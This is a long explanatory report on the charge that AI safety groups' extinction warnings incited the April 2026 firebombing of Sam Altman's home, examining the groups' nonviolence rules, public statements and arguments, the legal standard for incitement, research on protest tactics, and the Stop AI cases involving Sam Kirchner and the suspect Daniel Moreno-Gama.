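# How AI safety groups answer the charge that their warnings incite violence

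## The charge and the attacks behind it

Since about 2023 a few organisations have campaigned to slow or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence because they think it may kill all or nearly all humans, a possibility people in the field call extinction risk. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Within days a White House adviser and several commentators blamed the people who had warned of this risk. They call these people "doomers", a mostly hostile label for anyone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. The groups condemned the attack and rejected the blame.

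### The groups

Five organisations come up repeatedly in the dispute. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that grew out of an institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. For most of its history, its staff worked on the technical problem of making powerful AI safe. They now use books, essays and meetings with policymakers to argue for a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Soares also argues for a halt in the podcast episode *The AI Doomers*.

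The Future of Life Institute is a larger nonprofit that makes grants, lobbies governments and organises open letters. In a March 2023 letter, it asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

That letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. PauseAI uses lawful protest and lobbying to seek a halt to what it calls dangerous frontier AI. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Fortune, 2026), PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, now has local chapters around the world, and has the Future of Life Institute as its largest single funder. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation whose volunteers demonstrate and meet members of Congress.

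Stop AI came out of a quarrel over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use nonviolent civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she kicked them out. The two men started Stop AI in 2024, and its members protest at the headquarters of AI companies in San Francisco.

### The events of April 2026

Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, on the morning of the firebombing. He has pleaded not guilty, so the account below is the prosecution's. Most of it comes from an affidavit by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos in *Criminal Complaint* (2026).

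Villalobos wrote that at about 3:37 a.m. on Friday 10 April, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It started a fire on top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The officers who arrested him there found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document attacking AI and the executives who build it.

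Early on Sunday 12 April, someone fired a gun near Altman's house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* described this as a second attack on the home. But an OpenAI spokesperson said that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home, in a statement the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. Four days after the shooting, Nolan (2026) still called the motive unclear in *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*. The gunfire is often counted among attacks inspired by fear of AI, but on this evidence it does not belong there.

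Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama on 13 April with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said in the Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had acted to change public policy or to coerce officials.

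The state case is the more serious one. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain detained* lists eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder. The Associated Press (2026) reported that one count concerns Altman and the other a security guard at the house. The penalties range from 19 years to life, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). The suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

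In June police were still asking whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that investigators wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. A housekeeper had also found a gun in a room registered in his name. Maxwell reported no link between the woman and any activist group.

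On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, a California procedure that replaces prosecution with treatment. Ward said that he was in acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for the time being. As of 8 July, neither the allegations nor the claim of psychosis had been tested at trial.

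### Altman on the power of words

Altman himself raised the subject of dangerous speech within hours of the firebombing. "Words have power too," he wrote on his blog that Friday, in a passage that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduces. He was referring to a long investigation by Ronan Farrow that The New Yorker had just published, which questioned whether the public could trust him and which he called incendiary. He had brushed aside a warning that the article made things more dangerous for him, and now thought that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

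Altman soon regretted how he had described the article, writing "That was a bad word choice and i wish i hadn't used it," as The Verge reported. In the post that people cite against the safety groups, his example of harmful words was a piece of journalism, and he wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) also quotes his appeal to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", which he addressed to no side in particular.

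### Three versions of the charge

Others were more specific about whom to blame. They made three accusations, which most of the coverage doesn't separate, and an answer to one may not address the others.

The bluntest charge is that the warnings are incitement. On 12 April Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that doomers "need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". The Washington Post quoted the line in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, under the title *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. The commentator Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence, and that it had to stop. Mowshowitz, who collected her post and many like it, objects that this is a demand to stop discussing the subject at all, however calmly and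 whether or not the danger is real. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, came close to the same accusation when she asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, but she named no group.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, makes a more careful argument about radicalisation. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but objects that Elmore and Yudkowsky keep telling people that extinction is close when some of their listeners are young, anxious and looking for purpose. Such followers can turn to extreme action "even without explicit calls for violence", she told Goldman, and nobody should be surprised when one of them does. On this view, the speakers are at fault because they could have foreseen it. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* argues that this can happen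 because people who believe they live in the last days may conclude that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The article draws parallels with the Islamic State and with white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse. Both movements openly preach violence, so they are poor guides to what happens when leaders forbid it.

Part of Weiss-Blatt's argument has support inside the AI safety field. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He told The Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the safety community for the attack. But he also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that the field has to work continuously against radicalisation.

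The remaining version of the charge is that violence follows logically from what doomers believe. In the fuller text that The Verge printed, Krishnan's post went on, slightly misquoting the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'". He also told doomers not to "just rely on" condemning the attack and calling it irrational. If that is right, a believer who condemns violence is either confused or insincere, and further condemnations won't help. The Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* makes a similar argument at length. In one of the posts that Mowshowitz gathered, João Camargo argued that if Altman really were likely to bring about human extinction, assassination would be "clearly justified". Some of the other posters used the same reasoning to taunt doomers, calling them cowards for staying peaceful.

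All three versions of the charge also apply to people outside the activist groups. In 2023, Altman himself and the heads of other leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the warning alone incites violence, they incited it too. This is less of a problem for Weiss-Blatt's version, because she objects to insistent warnings of imminent doom aimed at followers.

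### Incitement and "stochastic terrorism"

The US Supreme Court defined incitement narrowly in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. It overturned Ohio's conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also "likely to incite or produce such action". Prosecutors must therefore show that the speaker meant to cause a crime more or less immediately and that the crime was likely to happen. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court held that urging illegal action at some indefinite future time is not enough.

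A book that calls for an international halt to AI development falls far short of the *Brandenburg* standard. It does not advocate a crime, and a crime that a reader commits months later is not imminent. Krishnan's "incite" is therefore wrong in the legal sense, unless someone produces quite different words from the ones he quoted. He may have meant it loosely, as most people do. But *Brandenburg* limits only what the government may punish, so a speaker it protects can still deserve blame.

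The looser meaning is often called "stochastic terrorism", a contested term that does not name an offence in US law. Those who use it mean that hostile public speech, repeated to a large enough audience, makes violence by some unknown listener more likely, even though the speaker never calls for it and nobody can predict who will act or when. This leaves out nearly everything a prosecutor must prove under *Brandenburg*, including the aim, the imminence and usually any advocacy of a crime, and keeps only a claim about probability. Weiss-Blatt makes this kind of argument, although in her remarks to Goldman she spoke of radicalisation.

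In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, a user called Tenobrus dismisses the whole idea as unfalsifiable and as a trick that both left and right have used to pin crimes on opponents. Another user answered with "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", the words that legend says Henry II of England spoke before four knights murdered Thomas Becket. Tenobrus called that plain incitement, which seems right in the everyday sense, since the king was talking to armed men who served him. The complaint about falsifiability is half right. No observation could rule out that somebody's rhetoric had raised the odds of a particular attack, but it is an ordinary empirical question whether people who hear the warnings are more prone to violence than similar people who do not.

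### What evidence would count

To support the incitement charge, a critic would need a passage in which one of the groups urges somebody to commit violence. There are many texts to search, including books, chat servers and Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which opponents have long read as a threat. The suspect's own messages on PauseAI's server matter less to the charge than what other people told him. Rules against violence that were in force before the attack count for more than a condemnation afterward, which is easy to make, as Krishnan implied.

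Weiss-Blatt's charge is about cause and effect. The main difficulty, which Mowshowitz points out, is that PauseAI's rhetoric may have changed the suspect, or he may have sought out PauseAI because he was already afraid. The dates in his case would help show which happened. Surveys can show whether people who expect extinction approve of violence more than others do, but experiments are better because researchers can randomly assign people to read a warning and then measure what they will condone. Proof of psychosis would not clear the groups, since Weiss-Blatt worries specifically about vulnerable listeners. What the groups could have foreseen also matters, and OpenAI had locked down its offices in November 2025 over a reported threat by Kirchner.

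People are also angry at AI for other reasons, which complicates any count of attacks. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers". Axios saw no clear trend in AI-related violence as of mid-April.

The claim about logic can be tested partly by examining the argument itself. Getting from "superintelligence would kill everyone" to "someone should kill Altman" takes more premises: that his death would slow the work rather than pass it to a colleague or a rival, that no lawful course has a better chance, and that murder is permissible when enough is at stake. Krishnan did not argue for any of these. Readers can check the writings of Yudkowsky, Soares and the campaign groups to see whether they accept them. Believers' conduct is also evidence, because if violence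 were the logical outcome, the people who have believed the warnings longest and most firmly should be the most likely to attempt it, or at least to approve of it.

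## What the groups' rules and arguments say about violence

PauseAI and PauseAI US both have written rules against violence, but only PauseAI US's rules clearly predate the firebombing. PauseAI US described them in a public statement in November 2025, after the reported threat against OpenAI's staff.

### The written rules

Every PauseAI US volunteer signs an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers consult the authorities and any security staff at the site before a protest. They also check the signs and sometimes reject one, because the group bans words and pictures that might suggest violence even by accident, such as images of blood. The group also bans figurative threats, so nobody can excuse a menacing slogan as exaggeration. One volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging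 to keep extreme views at a distance.

Organisers can enforce most of this on the spot, and Elmore had already parted with Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. But this is the group's own description, and it specifies no penalty for breaking the agreement.

The international group has two codes. People who join a PauseAI protest pledge to avoid "physical or verbal aggression", not to provoke it in others, to obey the law, and to report threatening behaviour and breaches of the code. The stated reason is tactical, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". Protesters are also asked, in a clause headed "Action over doom", to concentrate on workable solutions, which partly addresses Weiss-Blatt's worry about frightened followers.

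PauseAI's general code covers all its events and online spaces. It bans threats, intimidation, stalking and the sharing of private information. Members report breaches to a safeguarding officer, and responses range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities. PauseAI may also suspend someone while it looks into a complaint, and it may pass on information without consent if it sees a risk of serious harm. PauseAI promises an independent route for complaints about the officer or senior leaders, but the code lists the outside contact as "to be confirmed".

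PauseAI did not date either code, so neither shows what its rules were before April 2026. The general code deals mostly with how members treat one another and never mentions praising or justifying violence against outsiders. Moderators would probably act against a member who argued that killing an AI executive was justified, but they would have to read the word "threats" unusually broadly. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* tells members to look out for "distress, fear, or sudden changes in behaviour" as signs that a person may be in danger, though these could also be early signs that the person is becoming a danger to others. PauseAI's list of values does not include nonviolence, but it links to the protest code.

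### The condemnations

On the day of the attack on Sam Altman's home, Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). He urged the police to hold those responsible to account but made no argument about tactics.

In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and wished Altman and his family safety. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) quoted the condemnation on 12 April. PauseAI also argued that without organised peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint or offer them another way to help. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman much the same. The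 idea is plausible, but PauseAI gave no evidence for it, and the man accused of the attack had been on its public chat server for about two years.

The MIRI replies that circulated came from Soares and Yudkowsky under their own names, not from the institute. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares answered the claim that merely talking about extinction incites violence: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." His argument was about strategy, whereas Aguirre's was a moral judgement. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* later emphasised the moral point too, calling the attacks contrary to the group's aims but, "more to the point", morally wrong.

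### Yudkowsky's case against private violence

Yudkowsky gave the fullest argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he wrote after the firebombing. He accepts the libertarian point that all government rests on force, but he thinks the force used by a well-functioning state differs from a private attacker's because people can avoid it by learning and following the rules. Someone who pays his taxes knows he won't be shot. People also know where force can come from, since only a few bodies may use it. Yudkowsky says laws can still be unjust, but people are better off when they can predict and avoid violence.

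He then considers which kind of force could stop superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would put the specialised chips that large AI systems need in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. A ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in California as easily as one built next door. When backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them it would not protect anyone from AI built abroad. They later added limits on chip exports to their proposal.

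Attacking one person or company would not achieve this. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut his laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google gave up, its researchers would move to other companies, and Nvidia would sell the chips to someone else. No single researcher is indispensable either. If one died, another would make a different discovery a few months later.

Partial successes also do not accumulate. Stopping one coal plant keeps some carbon out of the air and leaves the world slightly cooler, but stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people. On Yudkowsky's account, everyone would still die, only a little later. The delay would be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and losing some of them does not slow the research proportionally.

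He concludes that unlawful violence would fail even for someone who has abandoned all moral scruples. In his analogy, a parent whose child has cancer should not start killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis, because that doesn't cure cancer. This answers Krishnan's "logical outcome" charge by rejecting the premise that an attack would help. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that safety advocates can compete in an argument but would quickly lose a physical fight against states and corporations.

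The essay is less convincing against Weiss-Blatt. Yudkowsky agrees that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave, but he says that they do ask, and that they can't be expected to succeed every time when some people in any population are mentally ill. Weiss-Blatt could accept all of that and still think that the warnings made an attack more likely. His real argument is that the danger is too great for anyone to keep quiet about, which will persuade only people who already take it seriously.

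### Airstrikes on data centres

Opponents often quote Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article against him. In it he called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", meaning one built in defiance of the ban. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing such training runs required it. He was contemplating war, and readers had reason to be alarmed. But he asked governments to enforce an agreement, with warnings beforehand, and did not ask any reader to attack anything.

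Yudkowsky complains that some accelerationists, people who want AI developed as fast as possible, invented quotations in which he called for "bombing datacenters" or "nuking" them. "Bombing" is a loose paraphrase, since an airstrike is a kind of bombing, but it leaves out the government, the treaty and the refusal to comply. Without these, a policy proposal sounds like a call for violence. "Nuking" misrepresents the article. He says that a conventional missile would do, and that he considers the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons one of the great achievements since 1945.

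The nuclear version comes from an off-the-cuff remark Yudkowsky made before he wrote the article. He imagined a future in which the United States and China had signed a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons to enforce a ban. When a reader brought this up, he replied that he had forgotten saying it and did not endorse it as a policy. "I recant and apologize for that phrasing," he wrote.

*Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism* reproduces an older reply in which Yudkowsky said he had been frank about the use of force so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty wasn't worth it. He also conceded that lawful force is not always right and unlawful force is not always wrong. One reader of the 2026 essay pressed this point, arguing that states can be capricious and that Parliament's war against Charles I drew its legitimacy from rules the king was breaking. That is a fair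 objection to any theory that equates the state with predictability, but it does little to justify throwing a firebomb at a house at night, because the attacker is not enforcing any rule that his victim could have known and followed.

### "It wouldn't work"

Critics of the safety groups object that "it would not work" is a weaker reason to reject violence than "it is wrong". A person who rejects murder only because it is ineffective might change his mind if he thought he had found a case where it would work. Mowshowitz considers this an impossible standard. He says people dwell on effectiveness because that part isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that murder is immoral. He gives both reasons himself, and adds that violence would be wrong even if it worked.

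When people put the same objection to Yudkowsky, he denied that he would support violence if it were effective and pointed to his 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued there that human brains are good at finding noble reasons for corrupt acts, so people who conclude that they must do something terrible for the greater good should distrust their reasoning. This rule covers the case that worries the critics, when someone's calculations seem to favour murder. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* puts more weight on strategy because Yudkowsky wanted an argument that would also persuade people unmoved by morality. That is sensible if a potential attacker might be reading, but even some sympathetic readers were uneasy about so much discussion of tactics so soon after an attack on someone's home.

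The objection about time is harder to answer. Yudkowsky admits that slowing some of the research would postpone the disaster slightly. If governments used the extra time to agree on a treaty, the delay would be worth something, which a movement campaigning for a pause can hardly deny. A reader of the essay pointed out that violence could be less promising than peaceful methods without being completely useless. The critics are right that the claim that violence cannot help at all is too strong.

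A weaker version of the argument still holds. Any one attack would cause only a short delay, because colleagues and rivals would carry on. It could also reduce public sympathy, provoke a crackdown on peaceful campaigners, and lead to government secrecy that made international cooperation harder. Since Yudkowsky thinks that only an international agreement can prevent extinction, even a small drop in the chance of one would outweigh a delay of a few weeks. This estimate could be wrong, but someone who wanted to justify violence would have to argue that the delay would outweigh the harm.

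Sincere believers can also take desperate measures that risk only their own health. On 2 December 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic.

### Does nonviolence work better?

Yudkowsky says that "statistics show" nonviolent movements succeed more often, but he doesn't cite any. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, classified each as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and recorded whether it achieved its stated goal. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They think the main reason is that peaceful campaigns attract many more participants, which makes soldiers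 and officials more likely to change sides.

These campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. None resembles a campaign for a treaty on computer chips. Movements also choose their methods partly in response to the conditions they face, and some may take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but controls can't remove it entirely. They also compared whole campaigns, so their figures are of little use in judging how one man's firebombing affects a movement that disowns him.

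Experiments come closer to that situation. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined studies in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some invented, and then rated their support for the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. The estimate for violent protest was -0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.19 to 0.12, so violence could have slightly lowered support, slightly raised it or had no effect. These results support Yudkowsky's claim that peaceful protest wins people over and violence doesn't, but they don't show that violence drives people away, as he also says. The experiments also measured opinions just after reading, and could not capture the effects of intimidation or a government crackdown.

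The claim that an attack must damage the peaceful part of a movement is less certain than Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz make it sound, so the case for nonviolence is safer if it also rests on morality. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate faction more when another faction used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, apparently because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. The result depends on people telling the two factions apart, which critics of PauseAI refused to do in April 2026.

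### Which words to drop

Mowshowitz largely agrees with the safety groups about extinction, but he thinks a few people on his own side use language likely to inflame others. He wants them to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and above all "mass murderers" or "child murderers". He also wants them to stop saying things like "what did you expect" after an attack, or suggesting that the laboratories brought it on themselves or that violence was inevitable because nobody had stopped them. He asks people to avoid such language even if they believe it is accurate.

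Mowshowitz defends plain statements about the danger if the speaker believes them. He says people may give their probability of extinction, call the creation of minds more powerful than humans a threat to humanity's existence, or describe an advanced AI as a weapon of mass destruction. They may also say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, which he regards as a claim about cause and effect, whereas calling someone a "mass murderer" assigns moral blame. One of his readers replied that the two are hard to separate, since courts jail drunk drivers for deaths they never intended. That is a fair point about ethics, but Mowshowitz's advice is about what a listener is likely to do, and calling someone a mass murderer gives an angry listener a target in a way that a forecast does not.

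This advice would not satisfy Weiss-Blatt, who objects to the repeated forecasts of imminent extinction themselves. Mowshowitz concedes to her that words can be dangerous without calling for violence, but he disagrees about where the limit should be, and neither has tested their view.

He believes PauseAI's opposition to violence is sincere and says no group is responsible for everyone who posts on its public server. He read its document on Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and found nothing wrong with the language. But he thinks PauseAI should take the possible effects of its rhetoric more seriously. He disliked the part of its statement that presented PauseAI as the peaceful path and argued that extreme situations like this one showed the need for a thriving pause movement. He thinks such talk could inflame matters for little gain.

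Later in 2026 PauseAI went further than he had asked and withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* discusses the email in which it did so. PauseAI wrote that attacking people's character was incompatible with its "fundamental commitment to nonviolence". Several readers who disliked Elmore's manner still thought this reasoning was bad, because people have to be able to judge whom to trust. They were right that it blurs a useful rule, because a ban on violence is easy to understand and enforce only if it doesn't also cover harsh opinions.

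The same readers argued about Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg trial" of people who work at AI companies. One described it as a call for state violence. Another answered that civilised societies hold trials in place of violence, and that he wanted one too. Elmore was not inviting anyone to attack AI workers. But the main Nuremberg tribunal sentenced twelve men to death, and the comparison is in tension with her group's ban on figurative language that people could take as a threat.

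Volunteers and protesters agree to these rules when they join, but the people Weiss-Blatt has in mind include those who read Yudkowsky's book on their own and never join a group. Even for members, investigators can't tell from a code of conduct whether a moderator noticed a warning sign or what anyone did about it. They need chat logs, police reports and witness accounts.

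## Stop AI and the Altman suspect: what the case records show

Two cases have tested how these groups respond when someone turns towards violence. Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025 after his colleagues contacted the police about him. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the suspect in the firebombing, had posted on the public forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. Much of the record comes from the groups themselves, which had reason to present themselves as careful.

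### A split over illegal protest

PauseAI US and Kirchner jointly held a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices on 12 February 2024. Kirchner was then organising under the name No AGI (artificial general intelligence). PauseAI US did most of the work and says the protest kept to its rules.

Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to carry out civil disobedience that included chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and blocking the way out, but PauseAI's leaders would not allow it. In November 2025, PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since the two men founded it. Members of the two groups still attend some of the same events. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Elmore spoke at a demonstration called Stop the AI Race in March 2026, and Goldman reports that Stop AI also took part.

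Stop AI had a policy of nonviolence from the start, and its members liked to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's research. The group counts property damage as violence but accepts breaking the law. Police arrested Kirchner and other protesters for locking OpenAI's front doors in February 2025. In August 2026, International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reported that another protester, Wynd Kaufmyn, had gone to jail for locking the company's doors.

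The split shows that PauseAI US enforced a rule against people it had worked with, but it doesn't show that anyone there expected Kirchner to become dangerous.

### Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner had other grievances besides extinction. WIRED found a 2024 press release in which he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in scientific discovery and took their jobs. By November 2025, when he was 27, the movement's slow progress had exasperated him. One member of Stop AI recalled him saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

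According to Stop AI, in the week of 17 November Kirchner assaulted a member who would not give him access to the group's money. Goldman identifies the victim as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. It is less clear what the money was for. City Journal, citing the group, wrote that Kirchner wanted to buy a weapon. Stop AI's public statement said only that his erratic behaviour and his remarks renouncing nonviolence had made the victim fear he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees.

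Members called the San Francisco police to express concern, but nothing came of the call. They met Kirchner later on the day of the assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. The group dealt with the matter privately for a few days. Members last had contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November. After he missed a court hearing over the door-locking arrest, they went to his home in West Oakland on Friday morning and found it unlocked and empty. Stop AI then alerted security staff at the major American AI companies, and at least one safety advocate from outside the group also phoned the companies.

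Shortly before 11 a.m. that Friday, someone called 911 about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. Goldman reports that callers told the police Kirchner had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". WIRED found a recording of police radio in which someone named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its staff to stay inside, and to remove their badges and avoid clothes with the company's logo when they left. A senior member of its security team told them there was no sign of "active threat activity".

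The public evidence that Kirchner threatened OpenAI is second-hand. City Journal considered it unclear whether he was the man in the 911 call. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and, while still in contact with him, had not believed he had a weapon or the means to get one. In *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site ynet, Kahan (2026) attributes the lockdown to the warning from Kirchner's fellow activists. If that is right, the lockdown is not separate evidence of a threat, because it was based on his colleagues' fears.

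Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman, and Kahan still described him as missing on 13 July.

Stop AI did most of what an outsider could ask. Its members refused him the money, called the police, expelled him and warned the people he might attack. Their response was weakest in the few days when they handled the matter privately even though they still knew where he was. They had judged that he was not an immediate threat and had already contacted the police once.

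Critics saw the case as a warning about apocalyptic talk. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* presented Kirchner as radicalised by it. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in Futurism, said that people can believe in an AI apocalypse and commit to nonviolence, but that the belief inclines them to think any measure might be justifiable. Kirchner's reported words fit that description, but they also fit a volatile man losing patience with a campaign that was getting nowhere, and he has not explained himself. The colleagues who reported him were campaigning for the same ban on superintelligence.

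### Two statements and a second founder

Stop AI named Kirchner on 22 November. It described the alleged assault, disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and said what it had done and what it did not know. PauseAI US focused on distancing itself from Stop AI, which it called "a completely separate organization". It explained the split and listed its own rules, but also disclosed the joint protest of 2024. Stop AI's statement would have been more informative for OpenAI employees who wanted to know how much danger they were in.

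Stop AI closed by telling Kirchner directly that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, "you haven't yet crossed a line you can't come back from". Its last words were "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on a forum called that ending "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack, and said that Kirchner must never work on AI issues again. Another reader took the remark about crossing a line to mean only that Kirchner had not yet harmed anyone, though Stop AI had just accused him of assault.

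The appeal to Kirchner is easier to defend than the slogan. The appeal gave him a reason to stop if he was thinking of hurting someone. The slogan gave him no such reason, and "We WILL win" could easily have sounded like a threat to the people locked inside OpenAI's offices.

Stop AI parted with Reichstadter too. He had staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, and in early December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises. On 14 April 2026, four days after the firebombing, Stop AI announced that it had removed both founders in 2025. According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, the group said they had made "provocative statements regarding violence". Duffy doesn't quote any of the statements, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. Stop AI also wrote that it had "always adhered to nonviolent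 activism" and that its "current leadership" was deeply committed to nonviolence. By specifying the current leadership, it partly conceded that the founders' commitment had been in doubt.

### Moreno-Gama's messages and writings

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's Discord server, which was open to anyone, about two years before the firebombing. He posted 34 messages there under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI says he had no role in the organisation, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. Elmore told Goldman that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising.

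On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder, a moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence. PauseAI says its moderators gave him one warning, over a message they found ambiguous, and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence.

"Ambiguous" is a fair description of the December post. Campaigners often tell one another that it is time to act, and banning everyone who said so would remove many members, so even a warning was fairly strict. But the moderator had evidently considered that the suspect might mean violence, and PauseAI does not describe any further conversation with him. Duffy reports that he remained on the server and was still posting in the weeks before the attack.

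PauseAI banned him once it heard about the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is normal practice there after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised investigators might need them. PauseAI itself disclosed the deletions, but it did not say how many messages the moderator had deleted or whether it could restore them, so the public largely has to trust its description of what he wrote.

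Stop AI's contact with him was shorter and more worrying. By its account, he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm "yes", and he stopped posting. The answer kept violent talk off the forum, but it also ended the group's only contact with a man who had just shown that violence was on his mind. Stop AI mentions no private follow-up or report to the police, who could have done little with one question from a stranger anyway. PauseAI had one ambiguous message from him, but the two groups kept their distance from each other and were unlikely to connect it with the question on Stop AI's forum.

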